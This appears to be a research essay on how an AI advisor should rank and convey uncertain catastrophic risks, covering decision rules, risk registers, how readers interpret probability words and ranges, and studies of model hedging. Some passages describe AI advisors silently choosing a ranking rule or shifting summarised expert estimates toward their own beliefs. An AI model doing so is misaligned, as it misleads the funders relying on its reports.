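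For B and C, the ranges alone show that members of the credal set disagree about which is more likely, because C's range contains B's. The member who gives C its lowest probability, 0.001, must give B at least 0.002, and so ranks B first. The member who gives C 0.25 can give B at most 0.03, and so ranks C first. Ranges that overlap without one containing the other, like those of the two countries, don't show whether the members disagree about the order. An advisor that has more than the endpoints of each range should check whether the same people hold the high figures for both risks before it reports that it can't rank them.

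### Maximality and E-admissibility

The same ideas apply to a choice of projects. Suppose B and C would be equally bad, and the grant-maker can pay for one of three projects that cost the same. The first halves the probability of B, and the second halves the probability of C. The third splits the money between B and C, and because two small teams are less efficient than one large one, it cuts each probability by only a fifth. A project's benefit is how much it lowers the sum of the two probabilities.

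A project is maximal if no other single project has a higher expected benefit under every distribution in the credal set. Halving B, halving C and the split are all maximal. The split qualifies because it does more good than halving B when C is more than 1.5 times as probable as B, and more good than halving C when B is more than 1.5 times as probable as C. Halving A's probability is not maximal, since it never lowers that probability by more than 0.000001.

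A project is E-admissible if it has the highest expected benefit under at least one distribution in the set. The split's benefit is 0.2 × (B + C), which is at most 0.4 times the larger of the two probabilities. Halving the larger probability has a benefit of 0.5 times that probability. The split is therefore not E-admissible, although no single project is better than it under every distribution.

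*Archimedean Choice Functions* (2020) notes that the two rules agree when the credal set contains only one distribution but are otherwise fundamentally different. Which rule is right depends on what the grant-maker wants. Someone looking for the best project can ignore the split, because some other project beats it whatever the true probabilities are. Someone who wants to avoid a bad mistake may want the split because it never does very badly. In Troffaes's example, a bet that pays 2.35 whether the coin lands heads or tails is maximal but not E-admissible, and the worst-case rule selects it.

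### Ranking risks and ranking projects

The catastrophe ranked first could be the most probable one, the one with the greatest expected harm (its probability multiplied by how bad it would be), or the one on which money would do the most good. If a permanent loss of control over AI (C) were more than 30 times as bad as an engineered pandemic (B), C would have the greater expected harm at every point in the ranges, because 30 times C's lowest probability, 0.001, equals B's highest. An asteroid impact (A) could overtake B only if it were more than 1,000 times as bad. A person who counts the loss of all future generations might accept a ratio like that if the impact would kill everyone and the pandemic would leave survivors who rebuild.

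The ratios depend on what counts as harm. Willis and colleagues consider four kinds: deaths, damage to ecosystems, the breakdown of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities, such as control over one's surroundings. A loss of control over AI might kill few people and still severely reduce human capabilities. An advisor can't use evidence about probabilities to decide how to weigh deaths against lost capabilities.

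Even a complete ranking by expected harm can be a poor guide to spending. Willis and colleagues report an annual chance of 0.000067 for a volcanic supereruption, or about 0.7% per century, which is roughly 670 times the chance of a 3-kilometre asteroid hitting Earth. But they know of no credible way to prevent an eruption, whereas engineers could try to deflect an asteroid if astronomers found it early enough. Someone paying for prevention could therefore sensibly choose asteroids, although warnings and evacuation could still reduce deaths from an eruption. Projects can also have drawbacks that a ranking of risks leaves out. Slowing AI development may lower the chance of losing control of it but would also delay its benefits, while deflecting an asteroid has no comparable drawback.

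### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between the good a project does and the good the best available project would have done. The minimax regret rule is to choose the project whose greatest possible regret is smallest. With two projects, the regret from funding one is greatest when the probability of the catastrophe it addresses is at the bottom of its range and the probability of the other is at the top, so only two cases need checking. The table again assumes that B and C would be equally bad and that the projects cost the same. In every row, a grant would halve the probability of B.

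| What a grant does for C | Project funded | Benefit if B is 0.002 and C is 0.25 | Benefit if B is 0.03 and C is 0.001 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves it | B | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.125 − 0.001 = 0.124 |
| Halves it | C | 0.125 | 0.0005 | 0.015 − 0.0005 = 0.0145 |
| Cuts it by 5% | B | 0.001 | 0.015 | 0.0125 − 0.001 = 0.0115 |
| Cuts it by 5% | C | 0.0125 | 0.00005 | 0.015 − 0.00005 ≈ 0.0150 |

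If a grant can halve either risk, the rule selects C, and the top of C's range would have to fall from 0.25 to about 0.03 to change that. If the grant can halve B but cut C by only 5%, the rule selects B. The choice changes when the cut to C is about 6.4%. The evidence on how much a grant would reduce the chance of losing control of AI is probably no better than the evidence on that chance itself. A grant-maker with money for one more study might therefore learn more by studying what AI safety projects achieve than by trying to narrow C's range.

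The calculation allows B and C to be at opposite ends of their ranges at the same time, which may be unrealistic. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, people who gave high figures for one risk tended to give high figures for others. Suppose that everyone who gives C 0.001 also gives B 0.002, everyone who gives C 0.25 also gives B 0.03, and a grant would cut C by 5%. On the low figures, funding B removes 0.001 and funding C removes 0.00005. On the high figures, funding B removes 0.015 and funding C removes 0.0125. B is the better project for both groups, so the grant-maker doesn't need the regret rule. An advisor that looked only at the ranges of the two benefits would have missed this because they overlap.

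Minimax regret also has the well-known oddity that a project nobody chooses can change the choice between the others. If a grant cuts C by only 5%, the rule selects the B project. Suppose a third proposal then arrives, for research that would cut C by 8% but would also spread biological know-how and raise B by a tenth. If B is 0.002 and C is 0.25, this project would achieve a net reduction of 0.0198, more than either of the others. The greatest regret from funding the B project therefore rises to 0.0188, while it stays at 0.0150 for the original C project and is 0.0179 for the new one. The rule now selects the original C project. An advisor that uses this rule should therefore be careful about which projects it lists.

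### Robust decision making

Robust decision making starts from a plan instead of a probability. Analysts run the plan through many scenarios, find those in which it does badly, and look for what they have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. Robert Lempert, who co-wrote the 2024 RAND report, helped develop the method at RAND. Willis and colleagues describe a similar process for catastrophes, in which stress tests of current and proposed measures lead to repeated revisions.

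Funding only the project that halves C does badly when C is much less probable than B. At worst, its benefit is 0.0005 when halving B would have achieved 0.015, so it achieves about 3% of what was possible. Funding only the project that halves B does even worse when C is probable, achieving less than 1% of what was possible. Splitting the money always achieves between 40% and 80%, because its benefit is 0.2 × (B + C) and the best project's benefit is half of the larger probability.

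This is a good argument for the split, even though the split isn't E-admissible, but it depends on measuring success as a percentage. If C is 0.25 and B is 0.002, the split lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.0504, while halving C lowers it by 0.125. The split's regret is therefore about 0.075, five times the greatest regret from halving C, so a grant-maker who counts the absolute chance of catastrophe would still choose to halve C. Analysts who use robust decision making have to decide how to measure success before they can find a plan that does well.

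They also have to decide which scenarios to include. If they judge a plan by the share of scenarios in which it succeeds, they treat the scenarios as equally likely, and adding ten more versions of an AI takeover would make AI projects look better. The method is safer for finding the conditions under which a plan fails. The grant-maker can then ask whether those conditions are plausible enough to worry about, which is an easier question than how probable C is.

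### When the worst imagined case decides

The main objection to cautious rules is that they let the most alarming estimate determine the answer. Ranking catastrophes by the tops of their ranges puts one that nobody has studied, with a range of 0 to 1, above every catastrophe that people understand. Ranking by the bottoms puts it last because of the same lack of evidence. Minimax regret is less extreme, but in the grant-maker's example, when a grant can halve either risk, it selects C only because the "concerned" group of 11 people gave C a probability above 0.031.

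A defender of caution can reply that the group had reasons for its estimate, and that nobody gets a second chance after a permanent loss of control. If a one-in-four chance is a serious possibility, ignoring it because others disagree would be reckless. This reply holds if the possibility is serious, but deciding which estimates are serious enough to go into the credal set means judging how believable they are, and people turned to ranges because they found that judgement hard.

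Different worst-case rules can select different projects. If the grant-maker wants the greatest guaranteed reduction in risk, B is the better choice, because halving B removes at least 0.001 expected catastrophes and halving C at least 0.0005. If they want the lowest worst-case risk afterwards, C is better, because halving B leaves at most 0.015 + 0.25 = 0.265 expected catastrophes and halving C at most 0.03 + 0.125 = 0.155. The second rule is easier to defend because people will have to live with the risk that remains, but an advisor that said only that it had been cautious could mean either rule.

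### What a likelihood-impact grid loses

Governments face the grant-maker's problem every time they publish a list of national risks. The UK's National Risk Register places risks on a grid with five bands for likelihood and five for impact. The latest edition, published in July 2026, contains 95 risks, counting linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). A pandemic from an unknown pathogen gets the highest impact score and a likelihood of 5–25% over five years.

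C has no square on the grid. The guide classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually does damage over many years. The government assesses chronic risks separately because, according to the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the usual assessments of probability and impact work less well for them. In February 2026, the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis was asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Jarvis (2026) did not say that it would, but pointed to a separate AI risk register in the science and technology department that includes them. Keeping C off the grid avoids inventing a likelihood, but a reader who looks only at the grid could easily assume that C is a small risk.

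Placing A, B and C on the grid anyway shows how much detail its bands remove. The table assumes each risk stays constant over the century.

| | Chance over five years | Likelihood band |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.000005% to 0.00001% | Below 0.2% |
| B | 0.01% to 0.15% | Below 0.2% |
| C | 0.005% to 1.4% | Below 0.2%, 0.2–1% or 1–5% |

A and B are in the same band even though B is at least 1,000 times as probable, while C could be in any of three bands. The impact bands are just as coarse at the top. In the 2025 register, the highest fatality band starts at 1,001 deaths, so an accident that kills 2,000 people and a pandemic that kills billions get the same fatality score. On the 2026 grid, a pandemic is in the same square as a failure of the water supply.

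In the 2025 edition, the register shows uncertainty on each risk's own page as lines extending from a dot, but the main grid shows only the position. Each position also represents a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", which by definition excludes highly unlikely extremes, and extinction would be among them. The time periods also distort the ranking, because the government assesses attacks over two years but accidents and natural hazards over five. An attack with a 4% chance in two years has about a 10% chance in five, so it appears one band lower than a flood that is equally likely per year.

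These faults matter less for the register's own purpose than they would for the grant-maker's. The government uses the register to plan for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties and power cuts, and a planner can stockpile medicine without knowing whether B is more likely than C. But the grid doesn't include what a project would achieve, so nobody should read it as a list of where to spend money first.

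### Leaving the risks unranked

In an assessment of six global risks that Congress required, Willis and colleagues give likelihoods for asteroids and supereruptions, but they describe the likelihood of an AI catastrophe only as deeply uncertain. For nuclear war this century, they report estimates from negligible to more than 80%. They also assess natural and engineered pandemics separately, reporting strong evidence that natural ones will become more common but little evidence about engineered ones.

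They decline to compare the six risks by probability because the evidence for several is too sparse, and because the risks come from such different processes that the comparison "would submerge more information than it would reveal". Their summary chart plots the quality of the evidence against how much of the world the consequences would reach, and doesn't show likelihood. They propose plans where the evidence is adequate, research where more work could reduce the uncertainty, and adaptable strategies where it probably can't.

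This represents C more honestly than a dot on a grid does, and a government can use it to decide what kind of work to do on each risk. It doesn't show how to divide a fixed budget between plans for one risk and research on another. Poor evidence is a reason for research only if the research could change what someone does, and the quality of the evidence alone doesn't show whether it could.

### Who should choose the rule

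If the evidence leaves B and C unranked, the rule for comparing their ranges determines which one ranks higher. An advisor that compares the tops of the ranges and reports "C is the greatest risk" has chosen a rule without telling the grant-maker. *Archimedean Choice Functions* observes that people often choose a rule because it is familiar, convenient or easy to compute. A language model may well do the same, and if one model advises thousands of funders, its choice of rule will affect far more money than any one funder's would.

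The grant-maker has a better claim than the AI advisor to decide how much caution to apply and whether to measure success in percentages or in absolute terms, because both choices depend on what the grant-maker wants. Singh and colleagues take a similar view of forecasting. They hold that the decision-maker has to say how to combine the ends of a range, because the forecaster can't do so without giving up its own uncertainty.

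Users who can choose the ranking rule can pick one that favors their own cause. A biosecurity charity could compare the bottoms of the ranges and an AI safety charity the tops, and each could say that an AI advisor had ranked its cause first. Choosing the rule before seeing the numbers would make this harder. But few grant-makers have an opinion about Hurwicz weights, which set how much each end of a range counts, and one who has to supply a weight will probably choose one arbitrarily.

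An advisor can often avoid asking the grant-maker for a rule by asking how much the grant could reduce each risk. The grant-maker may know something about this, and the choice between B and C in the regret table depends on it. Some answers make a rule unnecessary. If a grant could halve the risk of B but cut the risk of C by less than 0.4%, funding B would do more good at every point in both ranges, even for someone who was sure that C was the more probable catastrophe. Halving B's lowest probability (0.002) removes 0.001, and cutting C's highest probability (0.25) by less than 0.4% removes less than that.

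## How readers understand numbers, words and ranges

The grant-maker acts on the probability they infer from an AI advisor's answer, which may not be the one the advisor meant. Psychologists have run many experiments on such misunderstandings, mostly with forecasts about health, climate and security. None of the experiments below covered human extinction, and hardly any used probabilities under 10%.

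### People who say 50% when they have no idea

When surveys ask for the chance of a fairly unlikely event, such as dying from breast cancer, surprisingly many people answer 50%. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced the excess to people who say "fifty-fifty" to mean they have no idea. The excess disappeared when the researchers replaced the open question with a scale of explicit options.

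De Bruin et al. (2000), in *Verbal and numerical expressions of probability*, found that children, less educated adults and people who were worse with numbers were more likely to answer 50. People also answered 50 more often for events they felt unable to control, and global catastrophes are such events. They gave fewer 50s when asked what percentage of a population would be affected instead of what one person's risk was. That rewording isn't possible for C, because there is no population of civilisations to ask about.

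Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to estimate their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and then asked whether they had given a good estimate or did not know. People who had answered 50% were more likely than others to say they did not know. Estimates from people who said they did not know were also less closely related to their age and illnesses, and so less informative.

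Answers of 50% that really mean "I don't know" can badly distort an average. If 70 people put a risk at 5% and 30 say 50% because they have no idea, the average is 18.5%. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?*, developed two ways to estimate how many of the 50s in a set of answers are excess and to redistribute them. They applied both to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution, so the problem isn't limited to the public. But both methods correct a whole set of answers and can't show what any one person meant by 50%.

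All this evidence is about people who state a probability, so it doesn't show how the grant-maker would interpret an advisor's answer of "50%" for C. They might take the number literally or as an admission of ignorance.

Language models learned from human writing and may sometimes use 50% as people do. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked models what probability the word "impossible" conveys. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, sometimes answered 50% when it also had to explain its answer, on the grounds that it had no further context. Kauk's survey shows little sign of this, since most models answered close to 10%. But Kauk asked for a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed format, and an explicit scale makes people less likely to answer 50%.

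### Readers who turn words into 50%

The evidence about how readers understand words is better. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people in Canada and the United States an invented intelligence report about 1,000 displaced civilians. An analyst in the report judged it "likely" or "unlikely" that half of them would survive or, in another version, die. NATO defines "likely" as 60–90% and "unlikely" as 10–40%. Participants saw only the word, only the numbers, or both, and then gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind.

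| What readers saw | Best estimate inside NATO's range | Answered exactly 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Word | 39.9% | 23.3% |
| Word and numbers | 69.0% | 5.5% |
| Numbers | 69.2% | 2.6% |

Among people who saw only the word, the median estimate was at or close to 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely". Seeing NATO's definitions before the report did not prevent this. About 11% of these readers answered roughly 50% and gave the same number for the lowest and highest probabilities the analyst could have meant, compared with 0.3% in each of the other groups. Mandel and Irwin suspect that such people don't translate words into numbers at all. These people did no worse than others on a test of numerical skill.

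The scenario may have added to the problem, because the forecast was about *half* of the civilians and people who saw only the word had no other number to base an answer on. Numbers did not fully solve the problem either. About 31% of the people who saw only a range gave a best estimate outside it.

### Definitions in brackets

The US intelligence agencies have their own list of probability terms, in which "very unlikely" means 5–20%. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested three ways of presenting the list on 924 people, just over half of them Australian. Everyone read eight sentences from US intelligence reports and gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers meant. One group could open a table of definitions, one could hover over the term to see its definition, one saw the numbers in brackets after the term, and a fourth had no definitions.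 Only the brackets made a substantial difference, raising average agreement with the list from 32% to 66%.

These percentages measure how closely readers' ranges matched the official ones, not how many readers understood. Wintle and colleagues divided the overlap between a reader's range and the official one by the total span of the two. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so a reader who takes it to mean 1–15% overlaps by 10 points out of a total span of 19, which is 53% agreement. A reader who answers 10–15% gets only 33%, even though every value is inside the official range. Mandel and Irwin reanalysed the data with a measure that doesn't penalise narrow ranges. Agreement was higher throughout, and the brackets still helped.

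The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "unlikely" for those below 33%. Wintle and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the psychologist David Budescu, in which readers' answers matched the IPCC's definitions 27% of the time when the text linked to a table of them, and 40% of the time when the definitions were in brackets. Readers opened the table only about one time in eight.

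Budescu, Por and colleagues later tested the terms in 24 countries and 17 languages (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). According to Fordham University, the vast majority of readers took "very likely" to mean around 70%. For the most extreme terms, adding numbers doubled the share of readings that matched the definitions. *Lost in translation?* reports that Chinese readers' interpretations differed from the IPCC's definitions much more than British readers' did.

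The numbers in brackets can be narrower than the word's full official range. Budescu (2016) proposed to the IPCC that its authors be free to write "likely (65%–75%)" when the evidence supports it.

### Words for very small probabilities

The official lists have few terms for the probabilities in the grant-maker's example. The table's IPCC column gives the most extreme terms that fit.

| | Probability | NATO | IPCC |
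|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0001–0.0002% | Highly unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
| B | 0.2–3% | Highly unlikely | Exceptionally or very unlikely |
| C | 0.1–25% | Highly unlikely or unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely, very unlikely or unlikely |

NATO uses the same term, "highly unlikely", for both A and B. If readers also interpret these terms as closer to 50% than intended, the errors could be very large. Someone who took "highly unlikely" to mean 20% would overestimate even B's highest probability nearly sevenfold.

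Readers can also take a word to mean a lower probability than the writer intended. *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur* (Jenkins, Harris and Lark) describes experiments in which people saw a chart of possible outcomes and completed a sentence such as "It is unlikely that the floodwater will extend __ km". They tended to choose a distance beyond anything on the chart, as if "unlikely" meant "never". They did not do this when the sentence used only a number. They still did it with "unlikely (20% likelihood)", but the effect almost disappeared when the number came first, as in "20% likelihood (unlikely)".

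A number in brackets helps, but the word may still influence readers. Mandel and Irwin also cite an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the risks of a cancer treatment. People overestimated risks described with phrases like "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them much more when a word such as "common" was added. For small probabilities, a number alone may be safer than a number with a word.

### When readers take concern for probability

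In October 2005, Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people about to attend a meeting on avian flu how likely it was that the H5N1 virus would spread efficiently between humans within three years. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that public-health experts generally said about 10%, with a minority giving higher figures. Technology experts, who were there to plan how society could keep going in a pandemic, gave higher probabilities.

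The article's main explanation is that the technology experts saw how concerned the health experts were and assumed the probability was high. But a 10% chance was reason enough for concern, because 15% of infected people were expected to die. The survey can't establish the cause, and the technology experts may instead have heard both camps of health experts and sided with the more worried one.

An AI advisor could easily create the same impression. If it writes that C "deserves urgent attention" because the harm would be permanent, the grant-maker may conclude that C is probable. If they then multiply that inflated probability by the harm, they count the severity twice.

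### What language models mean by "unlikely"

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models, ten times each, what probability is conveyed by each of 11 expressions, such as "possible". They compared the answers with averages from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people but gave most of them higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% for models and 37% for people. The human average is misleading because some people take "possible" to mean close to zero and others close to 50%.

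The average values for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to 85 for people and about 96 for the models, so the models averaged about 5 points higher per word. If an advisor uses "unlikely" for higher probabilities than its readers do, those readers will underestimate the risk. There was weak evidence that the difference is larger for negative words such as "unlikely" than for positive ones.

Petridis and colleagues also asked each model to turn a number into a word and then, in a separate query, to turn that word back into a number. The most consistent model, GPT-5.5, missed the original number by an average of 4.5 percentage points. Four of the smaller models did worse than always answering 50, which would give an average error of 25 points. An error of 4.5 points is minor for a weather forecast but larger than B's whole range, which is 2.8 points wide. The test used whole percentages, so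 it couldn't measure errors in probabilities like A's.

Petridis and colleagues cite a finding by Belem and colleagues that models interpret the same expression of uncertainty as a higher probability when the statement it describes agrees with the model's existing beliefs. People do this too, but much less. An AI advisor that summarises expert reports could therefore shift the experts' estimates towards its own.

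*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models choose suitable words for numbers. For each simulated forecast, a model saw 100 estimates of the probability of an event such as a flood. It then chose one of seven terms for the event's likelihood and one of seven for the forecast's uncertainty. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high if the model's terms follow the order of the numbers and it uses the whole list. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for uncertainty. All nine models mostly described the uncertainty with moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", regardless of how spread out the estimates were.

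The uncertainty scores are low partly because of the test's design. Even the most widely spread forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, so "somewhat certain" reasonably described many of them. When the researchers scored the models against the variance of the forecasts instead of the sample size behind them, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. No forecast was centred below 5%, so the test didn't cover risks as small as A or B.

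The two studies also suggest opposite errors. In the first, models matched probability words to higher numbers than people do, so readers would underestimate the probability a model's wording stands for. In the second, judged by published definitions, models tended to choose words that overstated the probability, though GPT-5.4's average error was close to zero. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the task, so readers can't correct for it with a simple rule.

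### Training models to hedge

Language models often give answers that sound certain, even when asking again would produce a contradictory answer. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained small models to add a hedge that matches how consistent their answers are. For each training question, they collected ten answers from the model and calculated how often the other answers agreed with each one. They then added a phrase to each answer, from "impossible" for 10% agreement or less to "certain" for more than 90%, and trained the model on these hedged answers.

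The score measures how well a model's hedges match its consistency, where 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. One model, OLMo 2 13B, improved from 0.52 to 0.78, while just asking it to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. Its accuracy fell slightly, from 23.6% to 21.9%.

This is an improvement for factual questions. But if a model always repeated a published estimate of 10% for C, the method would teach it to add "certain" to that estimate. Eikema and colleagues acknowledge that a trained model can still be confidently wrong. Their phrases would also mislead readers if someone used them to describe how likely the events themselves are, because "impossible" would cover all of A and B and part of C.

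### What readers see inside a range

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that a range of probabilities always implies a single number for someone who has to make a decision. One of their examples is the range the US president received before the raid on Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad. Even if they are right, readers may disagree about which number a range implies.

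Many readers don't treat the midpoint of a range as the best estimate. In Mandel and Irwin's experiment, people who saw only "10%–40%" or "60%–90%" gave best estimates that were on average 15 points from the midpoint, as far away as the ends of the range. In the three studies in *At Home on the Range?* (Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory, 2015), people differed widely in which values inside a range they considered most likely. People who were better with numbers, and people who saw a best estimate along with the range, more often imagined a bell-shaped curve, with the middle values most likely. Simple graphics made readers' interpretations more alike.

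An advisor that adds a best estimate of 0.1 to C's range may be giving its honest opinion, but it also encourages readers to assume a bell-shaped curve that the evidence doesn't support.

Readers' wishes also affect how they interpret a range. *Seeing what you want to see* reports two studies in which people's motivations and worldviews influenced which values they thought likely in an ambiguous range. Skill with numbers did not explain this, but the effect was weaker when the researchers made the correct interpretation clear. With C, a reader who wants strict regulation of AI could settle on 0.25 and one who opposes it could settle on 0.001, and each could believe the advisor had agreed with them.

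Evidence that readers focus on the worse end of a range is mixed. Jenkins and colleagues cite one medical study in which ranges caused more worry than single numbers, and others that found no difference in perceived risk. In their own experiment, 246 people read that a flood or forest fire had a "20%", "15–25%" or "10–30%" likelihood of reaching a certain distance. The three groups were about equally worried and thought the event about equally likely. But the top of the widest range was only three times the bottom. For C it is 250 times, so readers have far more reason to notice the worse end.

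### Whether a wide range looks incompetent

A wider range is more likely to contain the truth, but many people take it as a sign that the forecaster knows less. In *Climate scientists' wide prediction intervals*, Løhre, Juanchich and colleagues showed people two forecasts of warming or sea-level rise from different teams of scientists, such as warming of 1.1 to 6.4°C from one team and 2.2 to 5.4°C from the other. Across four experiments, 45% of people treated the narrow forecast as more certain and 26% the wide one. When asked which forecast was more likely to be *correct*, only about 40% chose the wide one, even though it must be correct whenever the narrow one is.

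People also thought that the team with the narrow forecast had somewhat more expertise. On a scale from 1 (definitely the wide team) to 5 (definitely the narrow team), the average rating was between 3.3 and 3.5, depending on which question they had answered first. The forecasts gave ranges of temperatures and sea levels, and a range of probabilities might not have the same effect.

Experiments on probability ranges are more encouraging. Jenkins and colleagues told people that an expert had forecast a flood or fire as "unlikely", "20%" or "10–30%", and that it had then happened. The expert lost credibility in every case, but most with "unlikely", and there was no significant difference between the single number and the range. Dieckmann, Mauro and Slovic (2010), in *The Effects of Presenting Imprecise Probabilities in Intelligence Forecasts*, found that people looking back on a forecast tended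 to blame the forecaster less and find the source more credible if it had given a range. In one of their studies, though, people thought a single number was more useful when the probability was low, as it is for most catastrophes.

### Imprecision or disagreement

The same range can come from one expert who is unsure or from several who are confident but disagree. Readers of Jenkins's flood forecasts judged only one geologist, so the results don't show how people react to a range that combines conflicting estimates.

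People can agree on a phrase to describe a risk without realizing that they have different probabilities in mind. In 1951, US intelligence analysts agreed to call an invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, later asked his colleagues what odds they had had in mind. According to Issues in Science and Technology, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

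A range of "20% to 80%" would have shown the spread but not the reason for it. C's range has the same problem unless the advisor adds that the two ends come from rival groups. The reason could affect what the grant-maker funds. If one expert is unsure, more data might narrow the range, but if two groups disagree, it might be more useful to find out which assumptions divide them.

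## How hedged answers change what people do with AI advice

A grant-maker who reads C's range correctly may still rely on it too much or ignore it. Most experiments on this kind of reliance study hedges, phrases such as "I'm not sure" that make an answer sound less confident. A useful hedge makes people rely less on wrong answers but not on right ones.

### What users think a model knows

Users can't see how confident a language model is in an answer, so they judge from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how inaccurate those judgments are. They took the model's confidence from its internal probabilities. Their 301 participants, all US residents, read exam or trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

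The researchers scored both kinds of confidence in two ways. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and the share of answers that were right, so lower is better. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
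| Calibration error: users, usual wording | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: users, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination: model | 0.751 | 0.746 | 0.781 |
| Discrimination: users, usual wording | 0.589 | 0.602 | 0.593 |
| Discrimination: users, matched wording | 0.694 | 0.652 | 0.689 |

With the usual explanations, users could tell right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than by guessing, although the models' internal probabilities separated the two fairly well. On the exam questions, users erred mainly by overestimating the models.

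For the "matched" rows, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then kept only the ratings for which the wording fit the model's confidence. This closed between a third and two thirds of the gap in discrimination. But the result is simulated, since no participant saw only matched wording. The researchers also used the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the improvement for GPT-3.5 was a little over half as large. All three models are also old now.

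Longer explanations made users more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that developers contribute to the problem by training models on people's preferences, because people prefer longer explanations. An AI advisor that wrote five paragraphs about loss of control over AI and one line about asteroids could therefore make its figure for loss of control look better supported than its figure for asteroids.

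Better-judged confidence didn't lead to better answers. Participants saw the model's answer to an exam question before giving their own, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Wording matched to the model's confidence helped participants recognise doubtful answers, but they knew too little to give better ones.

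### A hedge in the right place

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested hedges on people who had knowledge the AI lacked. In their puzzle, a person sees a target pattern and tells an AI which pieces to place. The AI sees 24 similar-looking pieces but not the target, so an instruction like "the pink spiral piece" can match more than one of them.

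The 210 participants, all living in the UK, read recordings of such games and judged the AI's moves from the instructor's side. For each move, they could accept it, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. The AI placed the right piece only about 36% of the time. Each participant saw one of five versions of the same moves. The last column of the table shows, per 100 moves, how many correct moves participants did not accept plus how many wrong ones they accepted.

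| What participants saw | Correct moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Misjudged moves per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 57 |
| Message and description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% | 44 |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% | 33 |
| Description, with hedges from the model's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% | 46 |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 32 |

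Acceptance of wrong moves fell from 78.3% to 36.4% when participants saw a description of the piece and well-placed hedges. About half of this fall came from the hedges, and the rest came from the description, which let participants compare the piece with the target. Acceptance of correct moves was only 5 percentage points lower with the well-placed hedges than with the description alone. With hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, it was 18.5 points lower, and participants misjudged slightly more moves than they did without hedges. The differences between the model's hedges and no hedges were not statistically significant, so the model's hedges had no measurable benefit, though they may not have done any harm.

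Both versions used the same wording for the hedges. In the well-placed version, the researchers used the answer key to put hedges on 36 wrong moves and no correct ones, which no real system could do. In the other version, they asked the model how likely each piece was to be the intended one, and added a hedge whenever it spread its probability widely enough across the pieces. These hedges landed on 29 wrong moves and 13 correct ones. Since about 64% of all moves were wrong, 42 hedges placed at random would have landed on about 27 wrong ones.

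The misplaced hedges made participants less likely to accept the advice, especially when it was correct. A hedge cut acceptance from 87% to 49% on the 13 correct moves and from 57% to 41% on the 29 wrong ones.

A further test helps explain why the model's uncertainty was such a poor guide. When the researchers added look-alike pieces to the board, the model made many more mistakes, but its stated uncertainty hardly rose. It often just moved its highest probability to one of the look-alikes. An AI advisor could make a similar mistake with catastrophe C if it settled on one published estimate and overlooked others that fit the evidence equally well.

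### Why a hedge on every answer doesn't help

How much a reader can learn from a hedge depends on how often it accompanies wrong answers compared with right ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a hedged answer is wrong = odds that any answer is wrong × (share of wrong answers with a hedge ÷ share of right answers with a hedge).

If every answer has a hedge, the shares of wrong and right answers with hedges are both 100%, so their ratio is 1 and a hedge doesn't change the odds that an answer is wrong. For the hedges based on the model's own uncertainty in the puzzle, the ratio was about 1.3. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones without being asked to, a ratio of 2.2. That is useful when a hedge appears, but about three quarters of the wrong answers had none. Answers with a hedge were wrong 64.0% of the time and answers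 without one 40.2% of the time, so the absence of a hedge was little reassurance.

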